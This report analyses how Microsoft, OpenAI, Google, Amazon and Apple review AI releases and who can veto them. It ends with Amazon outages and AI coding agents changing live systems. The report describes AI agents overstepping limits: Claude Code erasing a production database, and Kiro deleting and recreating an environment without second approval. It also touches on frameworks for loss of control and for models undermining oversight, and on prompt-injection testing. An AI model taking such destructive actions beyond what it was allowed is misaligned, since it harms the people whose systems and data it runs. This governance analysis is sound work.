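Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review process in 2021. OpenAI trained frontier models and Microsoft put them into products such as its Bing search engine, so either firm could expose the public to a model the other had doubts about. Microsoft (2023) described the resulting body, the Deployment Safety Board, to the UK government in an October 2023 paper for the AI Safety Summit.

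The two firms had jointly set capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". For each review, staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, drawing on adversarial testing and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. Several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. Microsoft then ran a second review on the finished product, where engineers could add further safeguards and check whether they worked.

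On paper, teams had to ask the board. Microsoft called the process comprehensive, but in describing the board it did not explicitly give it the power to refuse, name anyone who could override a refusal, or mention a penalty for going around it. Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council for difficult questions, co-chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but the council had authority only within Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI shared the board, and no executive could give orders to both companies. If Microsoft wanted to ship a model and OpenAI's people objected, the outcome would depend on the contract or on who already had a copy of the model.

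### GPT-4 in India

By several accounts, Microsoft tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim in June 2024 in a New York Times story by Kevin Roose about OpenAI whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed the story soon afterwards. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied the claim, telling the Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4.

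The New Yorker returned to the episode in April 2026, in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises their reporting that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and that the users did not know they were trying GPT-4. Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, reversing Shaw's denial.

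An earlier statement from Microsoft was more careful. In February 2023 Bing's new chatbot was alarming people, most famously by calling itself Sydney and telling Roose that it loved him. Asked about earlier tests, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun trying "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be true of the first tests, but it doesn't show which model was running two years later. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently met Sydney months before Roose did, and that one complained about it in November 2022. The complaint doesn't show which model it was either, but it suggests that Microsoft had warning of the chatbot's behaviour.

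Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4. The claim that the safety board had not approved the test comes from Kokotajlo, the New Yorker reporters, and Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, whose account *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. These accounts don't fully agree about who at OpenAI knew. In Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI advised against the test, yet Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both can be true if OpenAI's staff objected to a plan and Microsoft then carried it out without telling OpenAI's leadership. Hagey is more critical of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who she says failed to tell the company's directors that the approval was missing. One of those directors, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

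If the accounts are right, Microsoft had to ask the safety board for approval before the test and didn't, so the board never had the chance to refuse. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored", which suggests there was no penalty. Microsoft wrote its public description of the board about a year after the test, and the rules of 2022 may have treated small trials differently. That would be a weak defence, though, because the people using Bing in India were members of the public, and a pre-release review is supposed to happen before the public gets the model.

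The evidence is better that the safety board could withhold approval when people did consult it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, another director, later learned it had approved only one. In Farrow's version, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for the documents and found no approval for the most controversial features. The safety board evidently didn't approve everything. But it may have rejected the unapproved features or simply not considered them yet, and a rejection would be much stronger evidence of its power.

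Toner has alleged more broadly that Altman gave directors inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024), so they could hardly know how well the processes worked. McCauley said in testimony for a 2026 trial that the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. These allegations bear on who can override a veto, because directors can't settle a dispute between a chief executive and a safety board if they hear about it only from the chief executive, and they may never learn that there was one.

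OpenAI could also advise Microsoft directly, but its advice had little effect in this period. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft that an early version of its model gave "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, and that Microsoft built it into Bing Chat anyway. Microsoft's paper for the UK government describes extensive red teaming with OpenAI before that launch. Both accounts can be true, because managers can decide to ship a product despite faults found in testing.

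It is unclear whether the safety board still exists. Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership in October 2025 without saying what would become of it. Even if it still meets, a joint board with OpenAI presumably doesn't cover the Anthropic and xAI models that Microsoft has added to its platform, so only Microsoft's own release rules would apply to them.

### Grok 4 on Azure

Microsoft decides which outside models customers can rent on Azure, its cloud service. In the summer of 2025, it was cautious about a new model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had moved quickly to add outside models. Engineers tested and deployed R1, from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, in record time. xAI's Grok 3 was added in May to coincide with Microsoft's Build conference, where Musk appeared with Nadella.

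Microsoft moved more slowly with Grok 4, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025). Days before the model was introduced, xAI's Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler statements on X. Microsoft's security teams spent July red teaming Grok 4 and reportedly found serious faults. Microsoft prepared a private preview for selected business customers instead of a general release, with no date for wider access. It made the model generally available to Azure customers at the end of September, nearly 12 weeks after xAI had introduced it.

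Microsoft had a real veto over xAI's releases on Azure, because Microsoft runs the servers and xAI could not put a model on them without permission. Only Microsoft's own executives could reverse a refusal. The veto applied only to Azure, however, and xAI went on selling access to Grok 4 through its own services.

It is less clear who held the power inside Microsoft. The red team may have been able to block the release, or executives may have read its findings and chosen to be careful. If Nadella could have launched the model regardless, the testers only gave him advice, which he took. The contrast with Grok 3 suggests that publicity mattered too. Microsoft wanted Grok 3 in time for a conference, but became wary of the next model after a scandal that could have damaged Microsoft's reputation with Azure's business customers.

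Microsoft controlled the service that reached users in both episodes. xAI wanted Grok 4 released but depended on Microsoft, which had doubts, so xAI had to wait. When Microsoft wanted to release GPT-4 in India, it already had both the model and the users. Reviewers are in a much stronger position if they, or someone on their side, control something the release needs.

### Apple's Siri delay

Apple stopped a release of its own, with no partner to object. In June 2024 it announced a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that would draw on a user's messages and other personal information and carry out tasks inside apps. It advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16. On 7 March 2025 it said the work was taking longer than expected and that it anticipated releasing the features "in the coming year".

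Apple did not name the person who decided. Bloomberg reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, and other executives had raised strong concerns after trying the features. It also reported that Robby Walker, a senior Siri manager, told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Even at 80%, five requests would all work only about one time in three, if the failures were independent. People probably won't forgive that in a phone they have bought, though they do in a demonstration.

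The delay to the Siri upgrade was more a management decision than a veto. It held because Federighi's group builds the operating system that Siri runs on, and nobody could easily have shipped the upgrade without that group. The people with doubts therefore didn't need a separate body to refuse on their behalf. The weakness of this arrangement is that it relies on the judgement of the executives responsible for the product. If Federighi had preferred to keep to the schedule, only a colleague of equal rank or the chief executive, Tim Cook, could have refused.

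The refusal also came nine months after Apple announced the feature, and Apple had already advertised it. Reviewers are under far more pressure to approve a feature once marketing has told customers to expect it, so a firm that wanted to protect its reviewers would require their approval for the advertisement as well.

Apple released its next major operating system, iOS 26, in September 2025 without the upgrade. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a more personalised Siri, which they expected that year.

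### Does a veto need a penalty?

A sceptic would say that the Deployment Safety Board never held a veto, because a veto that people can bypass without penalty is only advice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that launching the email assistant at the conference is worth $10 million to the product division, and that there is a 20% chance the reviewers will refuse. Asking them costs the division $2 million on average. If the division can ship without asking and no one is penalised, it has no financial reason to ask.

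If the firm discovers half of all unreviewed releases, a penalty makes asking for review the cheaper choice only if it exceeds $4 million per discovered release. With no penalty, reviewers can stop a release only if its manager is willing to stop, so they have no more power than advisers.

It also matters whether the penalty depends on harm. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, Musk's lawyer said that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and he gave his opinion on the assumption that its version of events was true.

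His principle is sound whatever happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Most managers who ship a feature believe it is safe, so punishing them only when harm follows won't deter those who are confident but wrong.

Defenders of required review can answer that reviewers have most of their influence before they decide anything. A team that must submit test results has to run the tests first. An engineer who expects a question about instructions hidden in emails will try to fix that weakness before the meeting. On this view, the detailed records that teams prepared for the safety board were useful whether or not the board could enforce a refusal.

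The public evidence for this effect is thin. Microsoft listed several safeguards in Bing Chat, including content filters, links to sources, a gradual release and a limit on conversation length, but the list doesn't show which of them a team added because a review was coming. Microsoft imposed the conversation limit after the chatbot had unsettled people in public, so users found a problem that reviewers are meant to find.

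Comparing what a team first proposed with what it released would be a better measure of a veto's effect than counting refusals. Reviewers who approve whatever they see would refuse almost nothing, but so would reviewers whose questions lead teams to fix everything before a refusal is needed. A firm could publish how many features changed during review, and how, without naming unreleased products.

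Each side has a point, but about different releases. When a product team is releasing an ordinary feature, with no conference or rival to worry about, it loses little by answering the reviewers' questions and may welcome them. Review probably improved GPT-4 and other models in this way. It could do much less for the people using Bing in India, because a team that skips review doesn't have to prepare for it.

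A firm could reduce that risk without threatening to dismiss anyone. It could require whoever ships without review to tell the directors within a day. OpenAI's directors would then have heard about the test in India from Microsoft, and McCauley would not have learned of it by chance.

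## The written release rules of Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Microsoft shared the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, but it also has its own release rules, as do Google and Amazon. Each company publishes a frontier safety framework for assessing whether its most capable models could help someone cause a disaster. All three also review the products that customers use, such as an assistant in an office suite, but publish much less about how those reviews end.

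### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five dangerous capabilities. Three are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy, meaning that a model can do expert work, including AI research, on its own. In February 2026 Microsoft added the other two, which are loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

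Microsoft first tests a model with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs them during and after training, before deployment, and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. For weapons, the rating is medium if the model gives some help to an expert developing a known threat, and high if it gives meaningful help to somebody with only a general scientific education. Microsoft may release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. It must add protections to a model rated high or critical until the rating falls to medium or below, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk enough.

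Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for loss of control or manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for these risks. A reviewer who wanted to stop a model on either ground would have no written limit to cite.

The assessment then goes to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must show that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The executives make the final decision. Microsoft does not explicitly give the assessors a right to refuse. They could perhaps withhold their recommendation, leaving the executives with nothing to approve, but it is unclear whether an executive could go ahead anyway. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

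The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's internal rulebook for all its AI, including ordinary product features. The company rebuilt it over the past year, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). A Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds, and a new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Some requirements apply to everything at a given layer, and others only in certain scenarios, such as agents or frontier models.

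A system requires a Sensitive Use review if it threatens someone's legal status, safety or human rights, or seriously affects their life opportunities. One of Microsoft's examples is a system that prioritises access to healthcare, so the hypothetical email assistant might qualify if a clinic used it to decide which patients' messages to answer first. Nearly 30% of the 450 or so cases in the latest year were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those, fewer than 30 systems, were in healthcare and life sciences. A hospital that switches on the standard Copilot would normally depend on Microsoft's review of the product as a whole.

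It is harder to find out who can refuse a feature. Microsoft writes that teams submit generative AI releases to receive "guidance" from experts, which sounds like advice. But it also describes central checks that teams have dealt with the risks before release, which sounds more like sign-off. The Responsible AI Council, made up of corporate vice presidents from across the business, holds quarterly oversight meetings. At last year's rate, about 600 generative AI reviews take place between meetings, so the council can hardly be deciding ordinary releases. It might settle occasional disputes, but Microsoft has not published an account of one.

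### Google

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if Google added no protections. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The new version also has lower, "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these tracked levels if it is stealthy enough and understands its situation well enough that Google can't rule out that it could undermine human control.

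Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It fully assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google can skip the assessment for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if a "governance function" accepts the risk. A firm's definition of a small trial can matter a lot, as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India shows, but Google at least requires someone to approve the exemption.

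Once a model reaches one of the levels, Google may deploy it externally only after the "appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. For critical levels, that judgment includes reviewing a safety case, which Google DeepMind (2025) defined as an assessable argument that the firm has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

Google used to be more specific about who did the judging. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, quoted version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). That version named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that would approve plans for dangerous models. Google joined the names with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which council would decide. By version 3.0, from September 2025,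 safety cases went to an unnamed governance function.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the AI governance research centre GovAI, praises the framework's earlier warning levels but calls its governance section thin, because Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The criticism is fair, since the section is only one paragraph long.

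Two months earlier, Google wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that a forum called Google DeepMind Launch Review approves model releases, so the forum can presumably withhold approval too. Google does not name the forum's members or anyone who can overrule them. It's also not certain that this forum is the framework's "governance function". Applications go through separate expert reviews and launch forums. The AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, only makes recommendations.

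Google describes one independent reviewer with a veto, a second AI model that checks each action the Gemini agent in Chrome proposes. It blocks any action that doesn't match what the user asked for.

In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that sets out a model's abilities and limits, although it had promised governments that it would publish such information. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release. Without the card, customers could not check how thorough the tests were. Google did better with Gemini 3, publishing a report on how it had tested the model against the critical levels and why it judged the model safe to deploy.

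### Amazon

The newest public version of Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework appears to date from 2025, though the company promised to revisit it at least annually. The framework sets three thresholds, for weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. This seems to be a higher bar than Microsoft's "high" rating, which requires meaningful help but not reliable success.

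Amazon's evaluators first try to find the limits of what the model can do, then test whether the safeguards contain it. If a model exceeds a threshold, they report this to the senior vice president of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership approves the protections and makes the "go/no-go decision". The senior vice president has an obvious interest in launching the model. Reporting to the security chief and the lawyers as well makes bad results harder to hide, but Amazon does not state that either can refuse a release.

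The framework covers models that Amazon develops, but not other companies' models that it sells through Bedrock, its AI platform. In a report to the OECD, Amazon described itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI, and applied the framework to its own Nova models. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that Amazon is now cutting back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model, which would also fall under the framework.

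Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes operational readiness reviews for ordinary reliability. Before a launch, a service team answers questions based on past outages, such as how it would detect a failure and how it would undo a bad change. AWS recommends the same reviews to its customers. The reviews are useful, but they can block a launch only if someone outside the team can reject its answers.

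### The rules side by side

| Process | What it covers | What triggers a review | Who makes the final decision | Can reviewers block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, frontier framework | Its own frontier models, and any model it retrains heavily | Legal scope, or retraining above a computing limit | Executive officers or their delegates | No explicit right; they recommend |
| Microsoft, Responsible AI Standard | Models, platforms and product features | A new generative AI release; extra review for sensitive uses | No named person for ordinary features | Unclear |
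| Google, frontier framework | Its own frontier models | First external deployment, or a material gain in capability | An unnamed governance function; Launch Review approves model releases | Probably, by withholding approval |
| Google, application review | Products and features built on its models | Launch of an application | Various launch forums | Unclear |
| Amazon, frontier framework | Frontier models that Amazon develops | Deployment, or a major update that could add capability | Senior leadership | No stated right; they report |
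| AWS, readiness review | Cloud services | Launch of a service | Unclear | Unclear |

The AI rules cover models and products, and individual code changes go through separate engineering approval, including the rules that Amazon introduced in 2026.

None of the three firms appears to have published a case in which these reviewers refused a frontier model or an office feature. The closest case is Grok 4's slow arrival on Azure, but the public learned the reasons for it from people who spoke to reporters.

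The frameworks also make refusal harder because all three firms judge danger partly by what is already available. Google may accept a model more readily if a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. Microsoft considers how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download, while Amazon compares its models with public research and tools such as internet search. This makes sense because withholding a model protects nobody if the same help is easily available elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else, since a reviewer may have to approve a model they would have refused before a competitor released something worse.

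### Which customer risks the rules reach

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frontier policies, including those of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared element is a set of thresholds at which particular capabilities would pose severe risk. The policies deal mainly with catastrophic risks, and Microsoft and Google both state that other programmes handle other risks. This division is sensible, because people who can judge whether a model would help build a weapon have no special skill in grading email summaries. But it means a bank or hospital depends mostly on product review, which is the part with the least public detail.

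Microsoft lists poor robustness, reliability and accuracy among the risks that its central teams measure, which would include errors such as the email assistant inventing a payment deadline. It treated accuracy as a key risk when it reviewed Copilot Cowork, but it has not published an error rate that would stop a release. Google (2025) described its launch requirements as focusing on safety, privacy and security. Google also measures the accuracy of its models, but it is unclear from this whether a product team would have to delay a launch because its product's summaries were often wrong.

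Security reviewers check for attacks in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, and Microsoft tested Cowork against this kind of attack. Reliability engineers handle outages. The faulty quota check that brought down Google Cloud in June 2025 could have passed every AI rule in the table, because no AI model caused the outage.

Neither Google's framework nor Amazon's requires a new assessment when a model gets worse. Google's calls for one when a model becomes more capable, and Amazon's when an update could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". If a new version wrote better code but left important points out of 5% of Portuguese summaries, up from 3%, the better coding might prompt a new assessment of cyberattack risk, but the worse summaries would not prompt one under either framework. Product reviewers would have to catch the decline, and neither firm has clearly said that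 a team must return for approval when the model behind a finished feature changes. Microsoft reported that Bing Chat staff in 2023 updated their measurements each time the product changed. This practice would probably reveal the decline, but it would not prevent the team from releasing the new version.

The published rules do not appear to make anyone responsible for asking whether a new feature makes customers too dependent on a single system, or whether they could still work without it. Reviewers assess one model, feature or service at a time, while a hospital may have moved its mail, files, meetings and AI assistant to the same supplier. The Exchange Online outage cut many customers off from their email and most of Copilot at once. Microsoft's executives are senior enough to ask about this dependence, but the recommendation they receive under the frontier framework concerns a single model.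 In practice, this leaves the problem to the hospital's own emergency planners, who can't see how Microsoft's services depend on one another.

### Claude inside Copilot

The rules become harder to follow when one company builds the model and another builds the product. For example, Anthropic might finish a new version of Claude that Microsoft wants to offer in Copilot.

Anthropic reviews the model, and Microsoft cannot add it to Copilot if Anthropic decides not to release it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework, commitments to third-party audits, and solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers.

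Microsoft's frontier framework would normally not apply to Claude in Copilot. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft retrains it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24). For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, that is about a thirtieth of the original computing power, so the framework would apply after less retraining if the supplier kept its figure secret. Connecting Claude to a mailbox and writing instructions for it requires no retraining. A more capable Claude could therefore enter Copilot without the executive approval that the framework requires for an in-house frontier model. Microsoft may still test such a model, as it did with Grok 4, but the framework does not require it to.

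This arrangement is reasonable in that Anthropic can examine Claude from the inside, and Microsoft would learn little by repeating every test without that access. It also resembles Microsoft's earlier arrangement with OpenAI, except that Microsoft had seats on the joint board that reviewed the model. There is no public sign that Microsoft has a say in Anthropic's decisions.

Microsoft reviews the feature under a standard that covers applications combining its own models with other companies' models. An agent such as Cowork also goes through the Sensitive Use process. The reviewers check behavior that Anthropic can't easily test, such as whether Claude sends an email without the user's approval or follows instructions hidden in a customer's files.

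Anthropic can stop an update from reaching Copilot by holding it back, and Microsoft, which controls Copilot, can decline to install it. But Microsoft can refuse only until Anthropic retires the old version. It then has to accept the new one, switch to another supplier's model or withdraw the feature. How long Microsoft can wait depends on a contract whose terms on this point do not appear to be public. Microsoft is in a stronger position because Copilot also has OpenAI's models, though it would have to test a switch to them too.

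Smaller changes could get past both companies' reviewers. Suppose Anthropic tightened a safety filter around Claude without changing the model's name or version. Its reviewers would see a safer model, but a hospital's assistant might suddenly refuse to summarise messages about drug doses, and Microsoft might learn of this from the hospital. Microsoft could protect itself by requiring notice of such changes and running a fixed set of test emails through Copilot every day. It could then turn the feature off or move it to another model, but only Anthropic could restore the old filter.

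### Executives or independent reviewers

All three firms leave the final decision on frontier models to people inside the company, and Microsoft's and Amazon's rules specify senior executives. One argument for giving executives this decision is that a board can dismiss one who approves a bad release, while a committee is harder to hold responsible, especially if the firm does not name its members. Microsoft also makes its executives responsible for judging whether the assessors tried in good faith to find out everything the model could do.

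Executives can also see more of the business than a safety reviewer, who may hold back a model without knowing that this leaves customers on an older one with a known weakness. Microsoft's council draws its members from engineering, sales and other functions, partly so that someone can make such comparisons.

Microsoft vice president Brian Fielder argued in the company's *Fast train to the AI frontier* that delaying deployment "does not eliminate risk—it often increases it". This is reasonable if the delayed release fixes a problem or helps defend against attackers. But Fielder was discussing how Microsoft adopts AI for its own staff, whom it can monitor closely and whose tools it can withdraw. His argument is weaker for a hospital that did not choose the release date.

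Supporters of independent reviewers can cite the Future of Life Institute's summer index, which found that companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. That finding covered Google DeepMind and four other developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon. Amazon's own rules raise the same concern, because the executive whose team built the model is among the first to be told that it is dangerous. The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence. Google had promised to publish one and decided for itself when to do so.

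Microsoft's AI Red Team is already separate from the groups that build models and products, and under the frontier framework, staff who are independent of the developers decide when to bring in outside experts. These people test models but do not decide whether to release them. OpenAI's written rules go further, since a committee of its board "may reverse a decision" on safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. The committee can therefore override management, provided the directors hear about the decision in time. Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that it supported a licensing regime for highly capable models, which would let someone outside the firm make the final decision.

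The need for speed is a good reason to let executives decide when to release product features, but a weak one for frontier models. Microsoft reviews about 48 generative AI releases a week, and an outside panel that took two weeks over each would stall them. A firm releases only a few frontier models of its own a year, so two-week reviews would cause little delay. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are also not the firm's customers, so executives who consider the whole business still overlook them. Independent reviewers should therefore have the final say on frontier models, and executives should keep it for ordinary features. At Microsoft, the panel would still not review Claude unless the company extended its framework to the models it buys.

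## Approving changes that AI tools make to live systems

Central reviewers at firms such as Microsoft look at new models and features. Engineers at the same firms make far more changes to services already in use, from an edited line of code to a deleted server. Few of these changes reach an AI safety reviewer, and the only person who can stop one is usually another engineer. AI tools now write many of these changes and carry out some of them. Such tools played some part in several Amazon outages in late 2025 and early 2026, though the company and the press disagreed about how large a part.

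### Who may change a running service

Change approval is a firm's rules for who may alter a running service and who has to agree first. Permissions limit what each person can do. Firms usually group them into roles, so that one role lets an engineer read a service's logs and another lets its holder delete a database. Reviewers decide which permitted changes go ahead. Under two-person review, a second engineer must approve a change before it takes effect. Senior sign-off also requires the approver to be more experienced than the change's author.

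Suppose an engineer wants an email assistant to wait longer for the model to respond before timing out. The engineer edits the code and runs the automated tests, a colleague reviews and approves the edit, and the deployment tool sends it to a few servers first. In an emergency, the engineer may skip these steps and type commands directly into the live system. Firms need this option because waiting for a colleague at three in the morning can add an hour of downtime, but it is also where one person's mistake can do the most harm.

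An AI coding agent can propose code or run commands on the live system. If it only proposes code, a colleague can still review it, though there may be much more to read. If it runs commands, nobody reviews them first unless the tool pauses for approval. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live database holding years of course data while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. A set-up mistake on a new laptop led the tool to misidentify what was safe to delete, and it erased the database. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for letting the agent make and execute the changes from end to end.

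Agents also make broad permissions more dangerous. An engineer who has permission to delete a payments database leaves it alone because they know what it is for. Brent Ellis, an analyst at Forrester quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, says that an AI will instead use "whatever resources it has access to" to reach its goal. That is probably too sweeping, since a model can often recognise a live database, but a firm can't assume it always will when setting permissions.

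One safeguard is to make the agent ask for approval before each step. Kiro, the coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025, does this by default, according to Amazon. But when engineers approve their own agents' commands, no second person reviews them. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human approval of AI actions breaks down under repetition. An engineer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands may well approve the next one without reading it.

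### Cost Explorer, December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer shows customers of Amazon's cloud what they are spending. In mid-December 2025 it was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, an Amazon AI tool, make changes, four people told the Financial Times in a February 2026 report. They said Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers operating them. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

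Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters and published a rebuttal the same day. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and led no customers to contact the company. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" and called this user error. It had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

In the post, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment or that the engineers had worked without a second approval. It also said it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon presented this as a routine lesson from a minor event, but the new rule closes the gap the employees had described, which makes their account more credible.

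The two sides disagree more about whether there was a second outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of "at least two production outages" in recent months, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Three employees said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first said that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its post, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if something failed inside Amazon without affecting AWS customers. But someone who read only the post might conclude there was no second incident.

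The December outage interrupted only one billing tool in parts of mainland China, but some later coverage exaggerated it. Tech Brew, for example, wrote that Kiro had taken down AWS for 13 hours. A 15-hour outage in October 2025 did take many customers offline, including ChatGPT. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) attributes it to a race condition, a fault that appears only when automated steps happen in an unlucky order. The fault erased the internet address of an AWS database service, DynamoDB, in one region. According to the published cause, no AI had written the faulty code. Ordinary automation can do far more damage than Kiro did if it has permission to change something that many services rely on.

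### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop failed repeatedly in early March. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. Three days later, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders. Amazon attributed that outage at the time to "a software code deployment". The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in a week.

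Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's underlying systems, emailed staff that its availability "has not been good recently". He turned the weekly operations meeting on 10 March into a "deep dive" on the outages. A briefing note for the meeting, seen by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes, as Rogelberg (2026) relays in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

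CNBC also obtained internal documents. Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), which summarises CNBC's report, says Treadwell conceded that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shop. This was a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect customers' orders and payments. Engineers had to get additional approvals (in practice, at least two-person review), document each change and pass automated reliability checks.

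Amazon published a second rebuttal on 11 March. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) joked about how quickly the company put out such posts. The table compares the main claims with Amazon's answers.

| Point in dispute | What reporters saw or heard | What Amazon published |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | A draft note listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and its cause was "unrelated to AI" |
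| AI-written code | Business Insider obtained a document that tied one store outage to the coding assistant Q | None of the incidents involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off | The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need it for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

Much of this conflict arises because the draft note covered a pattern of several months, whereas Amazon's answer covered outages "over the course of a week". Amazon could have had one AI-related incident that week and several more since the summer. A manager may have deleted the line because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and comparing the two versions of the note would not show which. The document that Business Insider obtained may describe the one incident Amazon acknowledges.

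Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule is also narrower than it appears. The reset reportedly applied to changes on the listed systems whether or not AI had helped to write them, so it was not a rule for "engineers working with AI tools". But an engineer who used AI on the payment system would still have needed the additional approvals. Treadwell may have planned a rule about junior engineers that Amazon then dropped or replaced with the broader one. That would explain why the newspaper reported the rule and why Amazon could deny it a day later, but there is no public proof.

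In the incident Amazon acknowledged, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", reasoning that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". That explains why the damage spread, but not why the engineer made the error, to which the AI tool's advice clearly contributed.

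### User error or AI error

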